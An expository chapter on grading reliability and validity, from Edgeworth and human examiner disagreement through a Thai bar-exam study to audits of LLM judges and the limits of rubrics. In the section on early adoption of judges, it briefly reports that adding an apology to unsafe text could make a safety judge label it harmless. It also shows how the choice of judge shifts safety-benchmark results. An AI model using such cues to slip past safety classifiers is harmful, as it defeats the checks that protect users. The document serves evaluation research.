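On one view, all these differences are errors around a true grade. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), the economist Francis Edgeworth compared them to errors of observation. He defined the *true mark* as the mean of the marks that an indefinite number of equally competent examiners would give. To test the comparison on something he could check, he asked 96 people to guess his weight. The guesses varied widely, but their mean matched his weight exactly, at 10 stone 11 pounds.

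Much of the disagreement between graders is clearly error. People misread tables, lose track of the argument in long answers and move towards a grade they have already seen. These mistakes don't reflect different views about quality, and they tend to cancel out when the grades of a large panel are averaged. There is also some evidence that the law professors' grades reflected something real about the students, since grades on the common question correlated at .71 with the students' grades in the whole course.

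However, averaging removes only the errors that graders don't share. Edgeworth also asked people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a small gold coin. The median of 80 answers was about 50, but the correct answer is 6. In the law school study, grades correlated at .56 with the length of the answer and at .25 with the quality of the handwriting. Length may partly reflect knowledge. But if most of the 16 professors gave a small bonus for neat handwriting, averaging their grades would not remove it.

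Edgeworth could weigh a sovereign to show that people had misjudged its weight. He had no similar check on examiners' marks because he had defined the true mark as their mean. His definition also doesn't specify who counts as an equally competent examiner. A panel of teachers and a panel of engineers would have different true marks for the bridge answers.

### Disagreement about what is good

On another view, some graders disagree because they have different and defensible ideas of what makes an answer good. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers, who included English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, used their own standards. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received seven or more. The median correlation between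 pairs of readers was .31.

Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, a way of finding groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found a core of general agreement and five "schools of thought", which accounted for most of the systematic differences. More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to individual readers, so much of the disagreement could still be error. Such groups can also arise by chance. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays and could not rule out chance as the cause.

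By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of 53 readers who correlate at .31 has a reliability of about .96, as high as that of the law professors. A new panel drawn from the same mix of people would produce nearly the same averages, even if its members belonged to five schools of thought. So a very reliable mean doesn't show that the readers' disagreement was error.

The South African education researcher Suellen Shay argues that competent academics mark differently because marking a complex piece of work, such as a thesis, is a form of interpretation. *Validating academic assessment* (Graaff, Reed and Shay, 2004) summarises her argument. Academics rarely discuss in detail how they mark, and most of them learn by doing it. They read a thesis in ways that no list of criteria fully captures. Shay concludes that complete consensus is out of reach, but she doesn't think that any mark is as good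 as any other, because academics can still question and defend their judgements. She also notes that two markers may give the same mark for different reasons, so markers who agree may still have different standards.

Yvonne Reed and colleagues compared the written assessments of three markers who had read the same postgraduate research reports. The markers shared many criteria but weighted them differently, and the researchers found four possible meanings for one criterion, the writer's "voice".

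The problem of weights arises again when several people grade the same answers. Suppose one grader gives originality 10% of the marks and another gives it 50%. If they agree about everything else, including how original each answer is, the mean of their scores is the score that a grader with a weight of 30% would have given. That weight may be a sensible compromise, but neither grader argued for it, and it can change when someone joins or leaves the panel.

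German examination law allows for such differences between graders. According to Nagl, examiners may set their own standards for a task as long as they apply them equally to every script, but they must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong.

### Reading the same answer twice

Appeals to interpretation can also excuse careless marking. If a grader really has a different standard, it should show up again when she rereads the answer. *Generalizability theory* makes this precise by dividing the variance more finely than the intraclass correlation does. Suppose several graders score the same answers on two occasions. The total variance of the scores is then the sum of seven parts:

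| Part of the variance | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Answers | Some answers score higher with nearly everyone |
| Graders | Some graders are stricter than others on all answers |
| Occasions | Everyone is stricter in one round than in the other |
| Answers × graders | A grader rates particular answers higher or lower than colleagues do, both times |
| Answers × occasions | Everyone changes their mind about the same answer, perhaps after learning that its main claim is true |
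| Graders × occasions | One grader becomes stricter in the second round and another more lenient |
| Rest | Lapses, moods and anything else that doesn't repeat |

Differences in graders' standards show up mostly in the answers × graders part of the variation, and lapses mostly in the remaining variation. When each grader reads each answer only once, we can't separate the two parts, so a surprisingly low score could reflect either a different standard or a lapse. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains this problem for the equivalent case of AI models and test questions.

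Here are two invented panels, one of graders with different standards and one of careless graders. The other four parts of the variance are zero.

| | Different standards | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| V(answers) | 4 | 4 |
| V(answers × graders) | 3 | 1 |
| V(rest) | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation between two graders | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Correlation between one grader's two readings | 7/8 = 0.875 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

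After one reading, the two panels look identical, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that adding graders would help both equally. Only the second reading shows that graders on the first panel mostly repeat their own grades.

Edgeworth reports an early test of this kind, in which Mrs Bryant of the North London Collegiate School marked 40 geometry papers twice, some weeks apart. Her two marks for a paper typically differed by 12% of the average mark. Pairs of examiners typically differed by 15% on a set of geometry and history papers, and by 28% on English compositions. These were different papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that geometry examiners differ from each other only a little more than one examiner differs from herself. It would have been more interesting to have someone mark the English compositions twice.

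The second reading has to come late enough for the grader to have forgotten the first. In EuroExec, each expert's direct ranking of the answers matched the ranking by their own scores fairly well, with a tau of .77. This is weaker evidence of a stable standard than it seems, because an expert who had just ranked an answer first was unlikely to give it a low score. A grader can also apply a bad standard consistently, for example by always marking down untidy handwriting.

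Steadiness may also explain an odd result about LLM judges. Arnal and colleagues had one grade the whole set, and its rankings agreed better with individual experts (.47 to .51) than the experts' rankings did with each other. That doesn't make it a better judge of quality than the experts. If two experts' scores correlate at only .34 because each expert adds random error to the same true grade, a judge that made no errors would correlate with each of them at the square root of .34, or about .58. But if the experts belong to different schools of thought, a judge with standards between theirs could get a similar result. Arnal and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the judge exaggerating the gaps between strong and weak models, and object that the judge misses the diversity of expert opinion.

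### A split among Thai examiners

The clearest test of the two views comes from the Thai bar examination. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges score the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions. Every grader worked from the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

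On two of the questions the examiners agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .75. On the third, about a company director's authority, alpha was −.34, and most of the trouble came from three answers:

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

In each case, the candidate reached the correct conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that is decisive in the model answer. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but there is no rule for reasoning that lacks the decisive citation. A lawyer could defend calling the reasoning unusable, because the conclusion lacks its main legal support, or good, because the candidate still reached the conclusion using some relevant law.

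A's low scores don't look like random lapses, since A gave similarly low scores to three answers with the same gap. General strictness doesn't explain them either, because A's average was more than five points below those of B and C on these three answers but less than a point below on the other 12. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between grader and answer.

Averaging gives a bad result here. The mean for the first answer is 5.3, which corresponds to "acceptable" reasoning, but none of the three examiners judged it acceptable. A majority vote would at least give a grade that an examiner chose, but a panel with two examiners like A would have reversed the result.

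On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 LLM judges had an average score in or near the range of examiners B and C, and three fell between that range and A. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, came close to A, but it was erratic, giving two of the answers 1 and 0.5 and the third 5.5. Its scores on all 15 answers correlated with A's at only .22. So none of the 26 reproduced A's minority reading. Agreement with the majority was also looser than the count suggests. The three large models the researchers studied most closely gave the first answer 5.5 or 6, which again means "acceptable" reasoning.

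Two colleagues and 22 machines disagreed with A, but that doesn't settle whether A was wrong. The machines' grades are not independent, because developers train language models on much of the same text and by similar methods. Even independent votes would only show which reading is more popular. If the regulation leaves the matter open, someone has to argue about how much the missing citation should lower the grade.

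The choice of an LLM judge can remove the minority view altogether. Developers often select the judge that agrees best with a panel's average, which would rule out any judge that read the regulation as A did. The remaining judges will then agree with each other and look more reliable than people. On the 15 answers, three leading models had an alpha of .77, compared with .36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, alpha was .79 for the models and .73 for the examiners.

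This evidence still comes from one dissenting examiner and three answers to one question. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −.09 to .71. B had graded all 50 answers to that question and A had seen only five, so they may have expected different things from a candidate. The examiners also scored each answer only once, and the researchers deliberately kept them from comparing standards beforehand. A difference in standards best explains the pattern, but nobody knows whether A would have given the same scores on a second reading or after talking to B and C.

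### What discussion can settle

Graders can quickly find a lapse by talking to each other. If a grader of the bridge answers had thought the repair would last 15 years, as the writer of Z did, a colleague could point to the table and the grader would lower Z's score. But the engineer would not move Y down just because the teacher pointed out that it skips the standard method, since the engineer already knew that. If graders still disagree when each can state the other's reasons, they probably disagree about standards.

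Agreement after a discussion is harder to interpret. The junior examiner may have seen her mistake or may have deferred to her senior colleague, and Nagl cites evidence that graders agree more with an earlier grade when they have seen it. Graders can write down their scores and reasons before they talk, and afterwards record what changed their minds. This helps distinguish good reasons for changing a score, such as a misread figure, from deference to seniority.

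Graaff and colleagues warn that academics seldom find time for discussion, and that it may harden a disagreement as easily as resolve it. Markers in Reed's department compared their assessments and then drew up a common set of criteria in bands, but they still could not agree on how much a student's use of language should count or what to do about "voice".

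## When graders agree on the wrong thing

The bridge example showed that graders can agree on an answer that is bad advice. Whether a grade is valid depends on what people conclude from it and whether they have good reason to.

### From an answer to a decision

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, proposed in 1992 that validity depends on the strength of an argument. Anyone who bases a decision on a grade makes a chain of inferences from the answer to the decision, and each inference needs its own evidence. For example, a university relies on such a chain when it offers someone a place on an engineering course because of a high mark for the bridge question.

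| Inference | What the university assumes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From answer to score | The mark reflects how good the answer is | The rubric gives Z nine out of ten |
| From score to expected performance on similar tasks | The student would do about as well on other questions of this kind | The student had practised a bridge question the week before |
| From expected performance to ability in the world | People who do well on such questions can assess real projects | Real projects don't come with a tidy cost table |
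| From ability to decision | The students with the most of this ability should get the places | The course teaches it anyway, and students mostly fail for lack of mathematics |

Agreement between graders supports only the first inference, and only in part. It shows that the score depends little on who gave it, but not that the score reflects the quality of the answer. The other inferences need different evidence, such as marks on several questions or records of how earlier students did on the course. A mark may therefore be good evidence of what someone learned last term but poor evidence that they will make a good engineer. A company that picks an AI system for its benchmark scores relies on a similar chain of inferences.

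The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways in which a grade can fail to reflect its *construct*, the ability or quality that people take it to measure. In *construct underrepresentation*, the grade misses part of the construct, as when the examiner's rubric had no points for noticing that the town might not need the bridge. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the grade is affected by something outside the construct, such as length, fluency or handwriting. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, since spelling matters in a spelling test but hardly at all in a test of legal reasoning. Both problems can occur when a grader can't follow the reasoning and judges the answer by how fluent it sounds instead.

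### Graders who all reward length

Suppose each grader's score is the sum of the answer's quality, a bonus for length and the grader's own random error. Let the variances of these parts be 1, 3 and 1, and let quality and length be unrelated. Two graders share everything except their errors, so their scores correlate at

(1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 1) = .80,

which is better than most of the panels in the previous section managed. But each grader's scores correlate with quality at only 1/√5, or about .45.

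Averaging doesn't remove the bonus that graders share for length, so adding graders hardly helps. The reliability of their mean score rises towards 1, but its correlation with quality can't exceed 1/√4, or .50. If the graders learn to ignore length, each one's correlation with quality rises from .45 to .71. The agreement between any two of them falls from .80 to .50, however, so anyone who looked only at agreement would conclude that they had become worse.

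The same mistake can decide which automatic grader people choose. Here are two candidates, tested against the original graders:

| Automatic grader | Correlation with a human grader | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Counts words and does nothing else | .77 | 0 |
| Measures quality without error | .45 | 1 |

A developer who picked the one that agreed better with people would choose the word counter.

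Real graders are not this bad, and long answers are often better. But surface features predict some of the human verdicts that developers use to test LLM judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On MT-Bench, a popular set of paired AI answers with human votes for the better one, such a predictor matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. The voters may have liked these features, or the better answers may also have differed in form. Either way, a judge could match about two-thirds of the votes without understanding the answers.

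Removing such a cue is hard. RewardBench, another collection of paired answers, was built to keep judges from succeeding by picking the longer answer. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs.

### Counting shared words

Before LLM judges, researchers often graded machine-written summaries and translations by how closely they resembled a reference answer. *ROUGE*, in its simplest form, is the share of the reference's words that reappear in the new text. *BERTScore* compares numerical representations of words in context, so it can give some credit for synonyms.

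Suppose the reference is "The town should repair the bridge". The answer "The town should not repair the bridge" contains all six of its words and gets a perfect ROUGE score, although it recommends the opposite. "Mending it is the cheaper option" shares only one word, "the", and gets one sixth. These scores are perfectly reliable, since the same text always gets the same number. They fail at Kane's first inference, because an answer can share words with a good answer without being good. The problem is worse for open-ended questions, where an answer such as Y may say something that no reference answer contains.

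### Audits of LLM judges

An LLM judge can respond to the word "not", but it may also respond to things that should not affect its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined three such biases. *Position bias* favours an answer because of where it appears in the pair, *verbosity bias* favours long answers, and *self-enhancement bias* favours answers the judge itself wrote. The paper is also a standard source for the claim that LLM judges can stand in for people. It found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

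In the largest audit since then, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges chose the same answer as human experts in 79% to 85% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only .38 to .51. The gap between the two figures averaged 39 points and was at least 34 for every judge.

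Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. The experts could choose either answer or call a tie, so chance agreement is about one in three, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about .78. The percentages leave out comparisons that the experts called ties, while the kappas appear to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges and experts disagreeing about which answers are equally good. That disagreement is a weakness, but it doesn't mean that the judges agreed with the experts by luck.

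The audit also found that a judge can be both consistent and biased. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge, at .992. But when the auditors showed it each pair of answers in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time instead of the 50% expected without bias. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of pairs on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of this bias. Swapping the answers reveals the bias, which rerunning the judge in the same order would only repeat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost none, so the bias is avoidable.

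The results on length are harder to interpret. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below .011, and Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias has become small, at least under the single set of instructions they used. But this correlation doesn't control for quality. If the longer answers were better on average, a fair judge would favour them somewhat, so a correlation near zero is not clear evidence of fairness. A more direct test is to add harmless padding to an answer and see whether the judge rates it higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this with eight judges and measured a bias of .55 for the smallest judge and still about .13 for the better ones.

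### Missing what matters

A judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would pass all these tests for bias. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. They say earlier audits of judges tested only the first condition.

To test both, the researchers edited sentences that reported scientific findings. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others made a claim go further than its evidence, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or by deleting "may". Three people read the original and edited sentences in pairs without knowing which was which, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect.

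Seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. They detected 38% of the edits that made a claim broader, 26% of those that made it more confident, and 21% of those that deleted a hedge. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56%. Most were small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. But developers often use cheap judges because they have many answers to grade.

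Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, looked for similar problems with a relative of the Rasch model. In their version,

probability of a score of k or more = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))),

where θ is the quality of the answer, βₖ is the level of quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to give at least k, and α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The researchers gave seven judges the same grading instructions with small changes, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They then checked whether the results stayed steady and whether at least 70% of the variation in the estimates of θ came from differences between answers. No judge passed both checks on every criterion.

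Choi and colleagues call θ quality, but they estimate each judge's θ from that judge's own scores, so θ is whatever the judge responds to consistently, which may not be quality. This matters most for images. With the instructions fixed, the judges graded images with a reliability of .80 to .96, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's scores, so they were probably measuring something other than what the people were rating. On texts, the estimates did rise with the human scores, and Choi and colleagues conclude that judges and people perceive the same quality on different scales. That conclusion seems too strong, since the correlations for individual texts were only .2 to .5.

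A judge may also depart from its own criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The scores on the five criteria left 26% of the variation in one judge's overall verdicts unexplained, and about 90% in another's. Good holistic graders can have sound reasons to depart from the separate scores, because they consider how the parts of an answer fit together, but allowing for interactions between pairs of criteria explained only about 3% more of the variation. Scores on most pairs of criteria also correlated above .93, so the criteria were not very distinct. These were older models, and today's judges may not do as badly.

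### The trouble with middling answers

A high average can also hide the answers on which a grader fails. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) studied answers to two biology questions about why smoking and anaemia make exercise difficult. A biology education expert marked answers from 152 Israeli high-school students against ten yes-or-no criteria. A second expert and several AI graders then marked the same answers.

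The table shows how many of the ten criteria, on average, each grader marked differently from the first expert on the smoking question. Here, GPT-5.2 used ten marked examples for each criterion, while the researchers trained the smaller model on 669 marked answers.

| Criteria the student met | Second expert | GPT-5.2 | Smaller trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.70 | 1.12 |
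| 6 | 0.43 | 2.96 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

GPT-5.2 matched the second expert on perfect answers but differed from the first expert by almost three criteria on middling ones. The older GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and both models showed it again on the anaemia question. Claude Opus 4.5 was erratic. It did better than the GPT models on the smoking question but differed by an average of almost four criteria on the anaemia question, possibly because the researchers had written the instructions for GPT-4o.

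So the measured agreement depends on which answers are in the test set. A set with many perfect and hopeless answers will make the grader look good, although teachers need the most help with the answers in between. Still, the study covers only two closely related questions. The two experts had also worked with this rubric together before, so part of what the models lacked may have been a shared understanding that the written rubric doesn't convey. The table also counts differences on single criteria, which partly cancel out if the student sees only a total.

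### Changing the judge

Because judges have different faults, replacing one can change the scores of systems that have not changed. A newer or larger judge may not be more accurate, either. Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's models on sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a statistically reliable improvement, and both involved replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up. The best judge also differed from one dataset to another.

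Using the same judge several times doesn't solve the problem. On one dataset, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority vote over five of its verdicts was right 48.2%. Its errors correlated above .94 from one vote to the next, so they hardly cancelled out. Panels of different models did worse than they would have with independent errors.

In safety benchmarks, developers send an AI system harmful requests and a judge decides whether the system complied. Two judges can agree on most responses and still report very different compliance rates. In a test from *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for such evaluations, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave the same label to 83.7% of responses. But GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of all responses as full compliance and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%, because whenever they disagreed about compliance, GPT-4o was the one that found it.

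Even changing a single judge's instructions can have a large effect on its grades. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions and had it grade six AI models' responses to the same 400 harmful requests. The measured rate of harmful responses shifted by up to 24 percentage points. The models' ranking was steadier, with a Kendall's tau of .89, meaning roughly one of the 15 pairs of models changed places.

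If a strict judge lowers every model's score equally, a buyer can still see which model is safest. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes cases where changing the judge reversed which of two models looked less safe. Rankings seem least stable in the middle. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under various combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The models at the extremes mostly stayed there, while those in the middle moved the most. This matters because people are more likely to need a benchmark to compare middling models than to spot the worst one.

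Another problem is that a safety score may partly measure competence. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small models on benchmarks that give a harmful response 0, an ambiguous response 0.5 and a clear refusal 1, so a model that replies to a dangerous request with gibberish gets half marks for safety. When GPT-4o judged 16 of the models, it labelled 55% of their responses to one benchmark ambiguous. A model's rank varied across 7.4 places on average, depending on whether ambiguous responses counted as harmful, safe or something in between. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it varied across 4.5 places. As with the renumbered essay scores earlier, the ranking depends on the number someone chose for a middle category.

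### Whether developers adopted judges too soon

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing that the judges were valid. It identifies four assumptions behind this: that LLM judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that their use can be scaled up safely, and that they are cheap. The paper concedes that the last is mostly true of the price, but the price leaves out costs such as the income lost by people who used to do the grading.

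Chehbouni and colleagues mainly dispute the assumption that judges can stand in for people. Most of the evidence for it is *convergent validity*, which means that a judge's scores correlate with human scores for the same quality. They argue that the human scores may themselves be invalid, and that researchers often compare scores for different things. Their example is SummEval, a standard collection of graded summaries. Its human graders rated the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5 and saw five summaries at a time. One later study gave its judge a broader definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked for either a choice between two summaries or a score from 1 to 10. Even if these judges' scores matched the human scores, it would be unclear whether they measured the same quality.

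They are also sceptical of the explanations that judges write. These usually sound plausible, but the studies they reviewed had not checked whether the explanations reflect how the judge reached its verdict. Surface cues can also cause judges to make errors in high-stakes uses. In one study they cite, adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety judge classify it as harmless.

If human scores are poor, however, low agreement with them is not strong evidence against a judge. Some of the technical complaints about judges are also out of date. In 2023 every judge in the MT-Bench study had strong position bias, but by 2026 several judges had very little.

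The best results in favour of LLM judges concern Kane's first inference, from answer to score. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels on 95.6% of JudgeBench's 350 items (kappa = .875). These labels record which answer is objectively correct, not which one people prefer. This is good evidence that a strong judge can recognise a correct answer when there is one, and such a judge would probably catch the misread column in Answer Z. But we learn little from it about whether the judge would see the merit of Answer Y, because that merit depends on what the answer is for.

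Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer in 95.6% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 62.4% for a predictor that Chen and colleagues limited to surface features. Surface features alone therefore can't explain Gemini's accuracy. Memorization might explain some of it, since these benchmarks are public and a model may have seen the pairs in training. Chehbouni and colleagues also raise this risk.

Yang and colleagues found that, on 200 answers to technical questions, the best judge agreed with the human labels more than people agreed with one another, with a kappa of .620 against .562. As with the business experts, a judge can achieve this just by making fewer random errors than people do. On PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs, people agreed with one another at .920, while the best judge reached only .753. People who agree that closely make few random errors, so the judge must have missed something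 they had in common. This could be an understanding of quality or a shared taste for a certain kind of answer, and kappa would be the same either way.

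## Dividing quality into criteria

A rubric lists what graders should reward, which leaves them less room to reward length or a fluent style. It also lets respondents see where they gained or lost marks. But it makes grades more valid only if the quality of an answer can be divided into the criteria it lists.

### Kinds of rubric

A holistic rubric describes whole answers at each level of the scale, while an analytic one lists separate criteria. Either kind can be *generic*, which means that it applies to every task of a certain type, or *task-specific*, which means that someone wrote it for one question. Rubrics for the bridge question might contain lines like these:

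| | Generic | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | "Level 5: well argued, accurate and easy to follow" | "Level 5: gives the council sound advice about the bridge and supports it from the data" |
| Analytic | "Accuracy: 0 to 5 points" | "Works out the yearly cost of repair: 0 to 2 points" |

A generic rubric takes little work per question because it serves thousands of them, but the grader has to work out what a good answer to each question would contain. A task-specific rubric takes up experts' time. According to Nagl, each item in PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, took about three expert hours to build, including its rubric.

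In law, writing a reference solution for each case seems to be worth the extra work. Nagl describes an LLM judge that scored the correctness of legal answers using only generic criteria, and its scores correlated with those of legal experts at just .02 to .08. The judge in BenGER, the German benchmark, also used general criteria but had a reference solution for each case. Its grades correlated at .76 with the mean grade from three human graders.

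### What a total assumes

Most analytic rubrics end in a total. If s₁ is an answer's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on,

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Adding up scores on separate criteria requires evenly spaced levels, as any sum of scores does. It also assumes that the criteria cover everything that matters about the answer, that a grader can judge each criterion separately, and that a point on one is worth the same whatever the rest of the answer is like. Finally, it assumes that strength on one criterion makes up for failure on another.

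Suppose the examiner in the bridge example tries a new rubric with five criteria worth two points each. Suppose also that Y's author wrote in a hurry and is hard to follow.

| Criterion | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of repair | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of replacement | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Traffic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advice that follows from the figures used | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 8 |

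Z gets twice as many points as Y, although Z's advice would waste millions of pounds and Y's may be the best of the three. A clearly written version of Y would still get only 6.

All three assumptions fail here. The list isn't complete, because it has no points for asking whether the town needs the bridge. The criteria aren't separate either, because Z earns two points for advice that follows from its figures, but good reasoning from a wrong figure is of little use to the council. Z's clear prose and correct traffic counts also make up, in the score, for a mistake that ruins the recommendation.

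No set of positive weights would put Y first, because Z scores at least as high as Y on every criterion and higher on two. The examiner would have to change the criteria or the way she combines them.

### Sadler's objection

The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that such failures are built into the method. Any usable rubric includes only a small sample of the criteria that could matter. Published rubrics for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from existing lists and could have found more. Some answers will therefore be good because of something that isn't on the rubric.

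A longer list of criteria would not solve the problem. Criteria that look distinct often overlap when graders apply them, so by the fourth or fifth there is little left to judge. Some qualities also matter only in combination. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and adding up the six scores leaves them all out. Sadler adds that experienced graders can recognise some qualities that nobody has managed to put into words, and which therefore can't be listed.

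Sadler considers a set of criteria good enough if it passes two tests. Nobody can find or invent an outstanding answer that doesn't excel on all the criteria, or a poor answer that does. If Y is right, the bridge rubric fails both tests, because Y is outstanding advice but gets only 4 points, while X gets full marks for telling the town to spend £4 million on a bridge it doesn't need.

According to Sadler, many teachers already know that their totals can be wrong. They form a view of the whole answer as they read, and if the total doesn't match that view, they adjust the scores on the criteria until it does. The student then receives a table of marks that seems to explain the grade, although the teacher chose the marks to fit it. A teacher who notices an important quality that isn't on the list must either reward it, breaking an implied promise to judge only by the published criteria, or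 ignore it and give a grade she believes is wrong.

Totals can also hide disagreement. If each of five criteria is worth 0, 1 or 2 points, there are 51 ways to get a total of 5 but only one way to get 10. Two graders who both award 5 may disagree about every criterion. Sadler reports that graders often agree on the grade while differing substantially on the criteria, which makes the marks for each criterion poor feedback.

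The evidence for these habits comes from conversations with academics, so it's unclear how common the habits are. The argument shows that fixed criteria will misjudge some answers, but not that holistic graders would misjudge fewer. Sadler concedes that holistic graders drift over a long session, let one script affect the grade of the next, and are influenced by what they know about the student. In Diederich and colleagues' study, readers who used their own standards agreed only weakly. But attorneys in the JudgmentBench study ordered answers far better by comparing them as wholes than by scoring them with rubrics. A grader who may depart from the list can recognize what is good about Y, but she can also reward irrelevant features such as neat handwriting.

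### Leaving room for judgement

Rubrics can be more flexible than a fixed list of criteria whose scores are simply added up. Nagl discusses several ways to do this, mostly for German law examinations, and they can be tried on the bridge.

If the examiner reads Y and realises that the rubric should have covered whether the town needs the bridge, she can add that criterion, record the change and regrade every script, so that all candidates face the same standard. The candidates didn't know about the new criterion when they wrote, but anyone advising a council could have expected it.

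She can also write a separate path for answers that take another route. Y makes the cost comparison irrelevant, so on its path the grader might check whether the upstream crossing has enough room, whether the junctions can handle the extra traffic and how long the detour is. If an answer follows a path that nobody foresaw, Nagl recommends sending it to the examiner, since a grader who has only the list can't score it properly.

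Naming disqualifying errors prevents an answer's strengths from making up for those failures. The examiner might cap an answer at 4 if its recommendation depends on a misread figure, which would lower Z from 8 to 4. Sadler describes a stricter rule, the *conjunctive* rule, under which an answer must reach a minimum on every criterion to earn a given grade. German examiners disagree about which errors should fail a script on their own, and according to the literature Nagl cites, they should decide before they start grading. The teacher in the bridge example would reject the cap on Z because she is testing the method.

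Finally, the rubric can reserve a few points for an overall judgement. Nagl suggests up to a tenth of the total, which the grader may award only with a written reason, such as that the solution is sound but the rubric didn't foresee it. Some German schemes let graders distribute a larger pool by general impression, which Nagl rejects because nobody can check it. A tenth of the total is enough to correct small injustices, but it is only one point for the bridge, so Y would still be far behind Z. An answer like Y needs a separate way to earn points.

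These changes answer much of Sadler's objection, but only by accepting part of it. The examiner has to recognise that Y is good before she can amend the rubric to reward it, and a grader who merely follows the original list will still give Y a 4. Once she has amended the rubric, she can apply her insight to every script, and others can see and dispute it.

### When a good answer removes a question

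Alternative paths create an arithmetic problem, which Nagl illustrates with a legal case. Question A is worth 4 points and determines whether question B, worth 6, arises. For example, A might be whether two people made a contract, and B whether one of them broke it. In the model solution there was a contract, but a candidate can also defend the view that there wasn't. A candidate who takes this view can stop after A, because there is no contract to break.

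Suppose one candidate follows the model solution and gets 3 of the 4 points on A and 3 of the 6 on B. Another argues just as well that there was no contract, gets 3 points on A and does not go on to B.

| | Points | Out of 10 | Out of the points available on that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a contract | 3 + 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Finds no contract | 3 | 30% | 75% |

If the examiner divides by 10, the second candidate loses half her grade for reaching a conclusion that the law allows. If the examiner divides by 4, the second candidate beats someone who did equally well on A and then answered a further question. Neither total is fair, and no formula can fix this, because the script doesn't show how the second candidate would have handled B.

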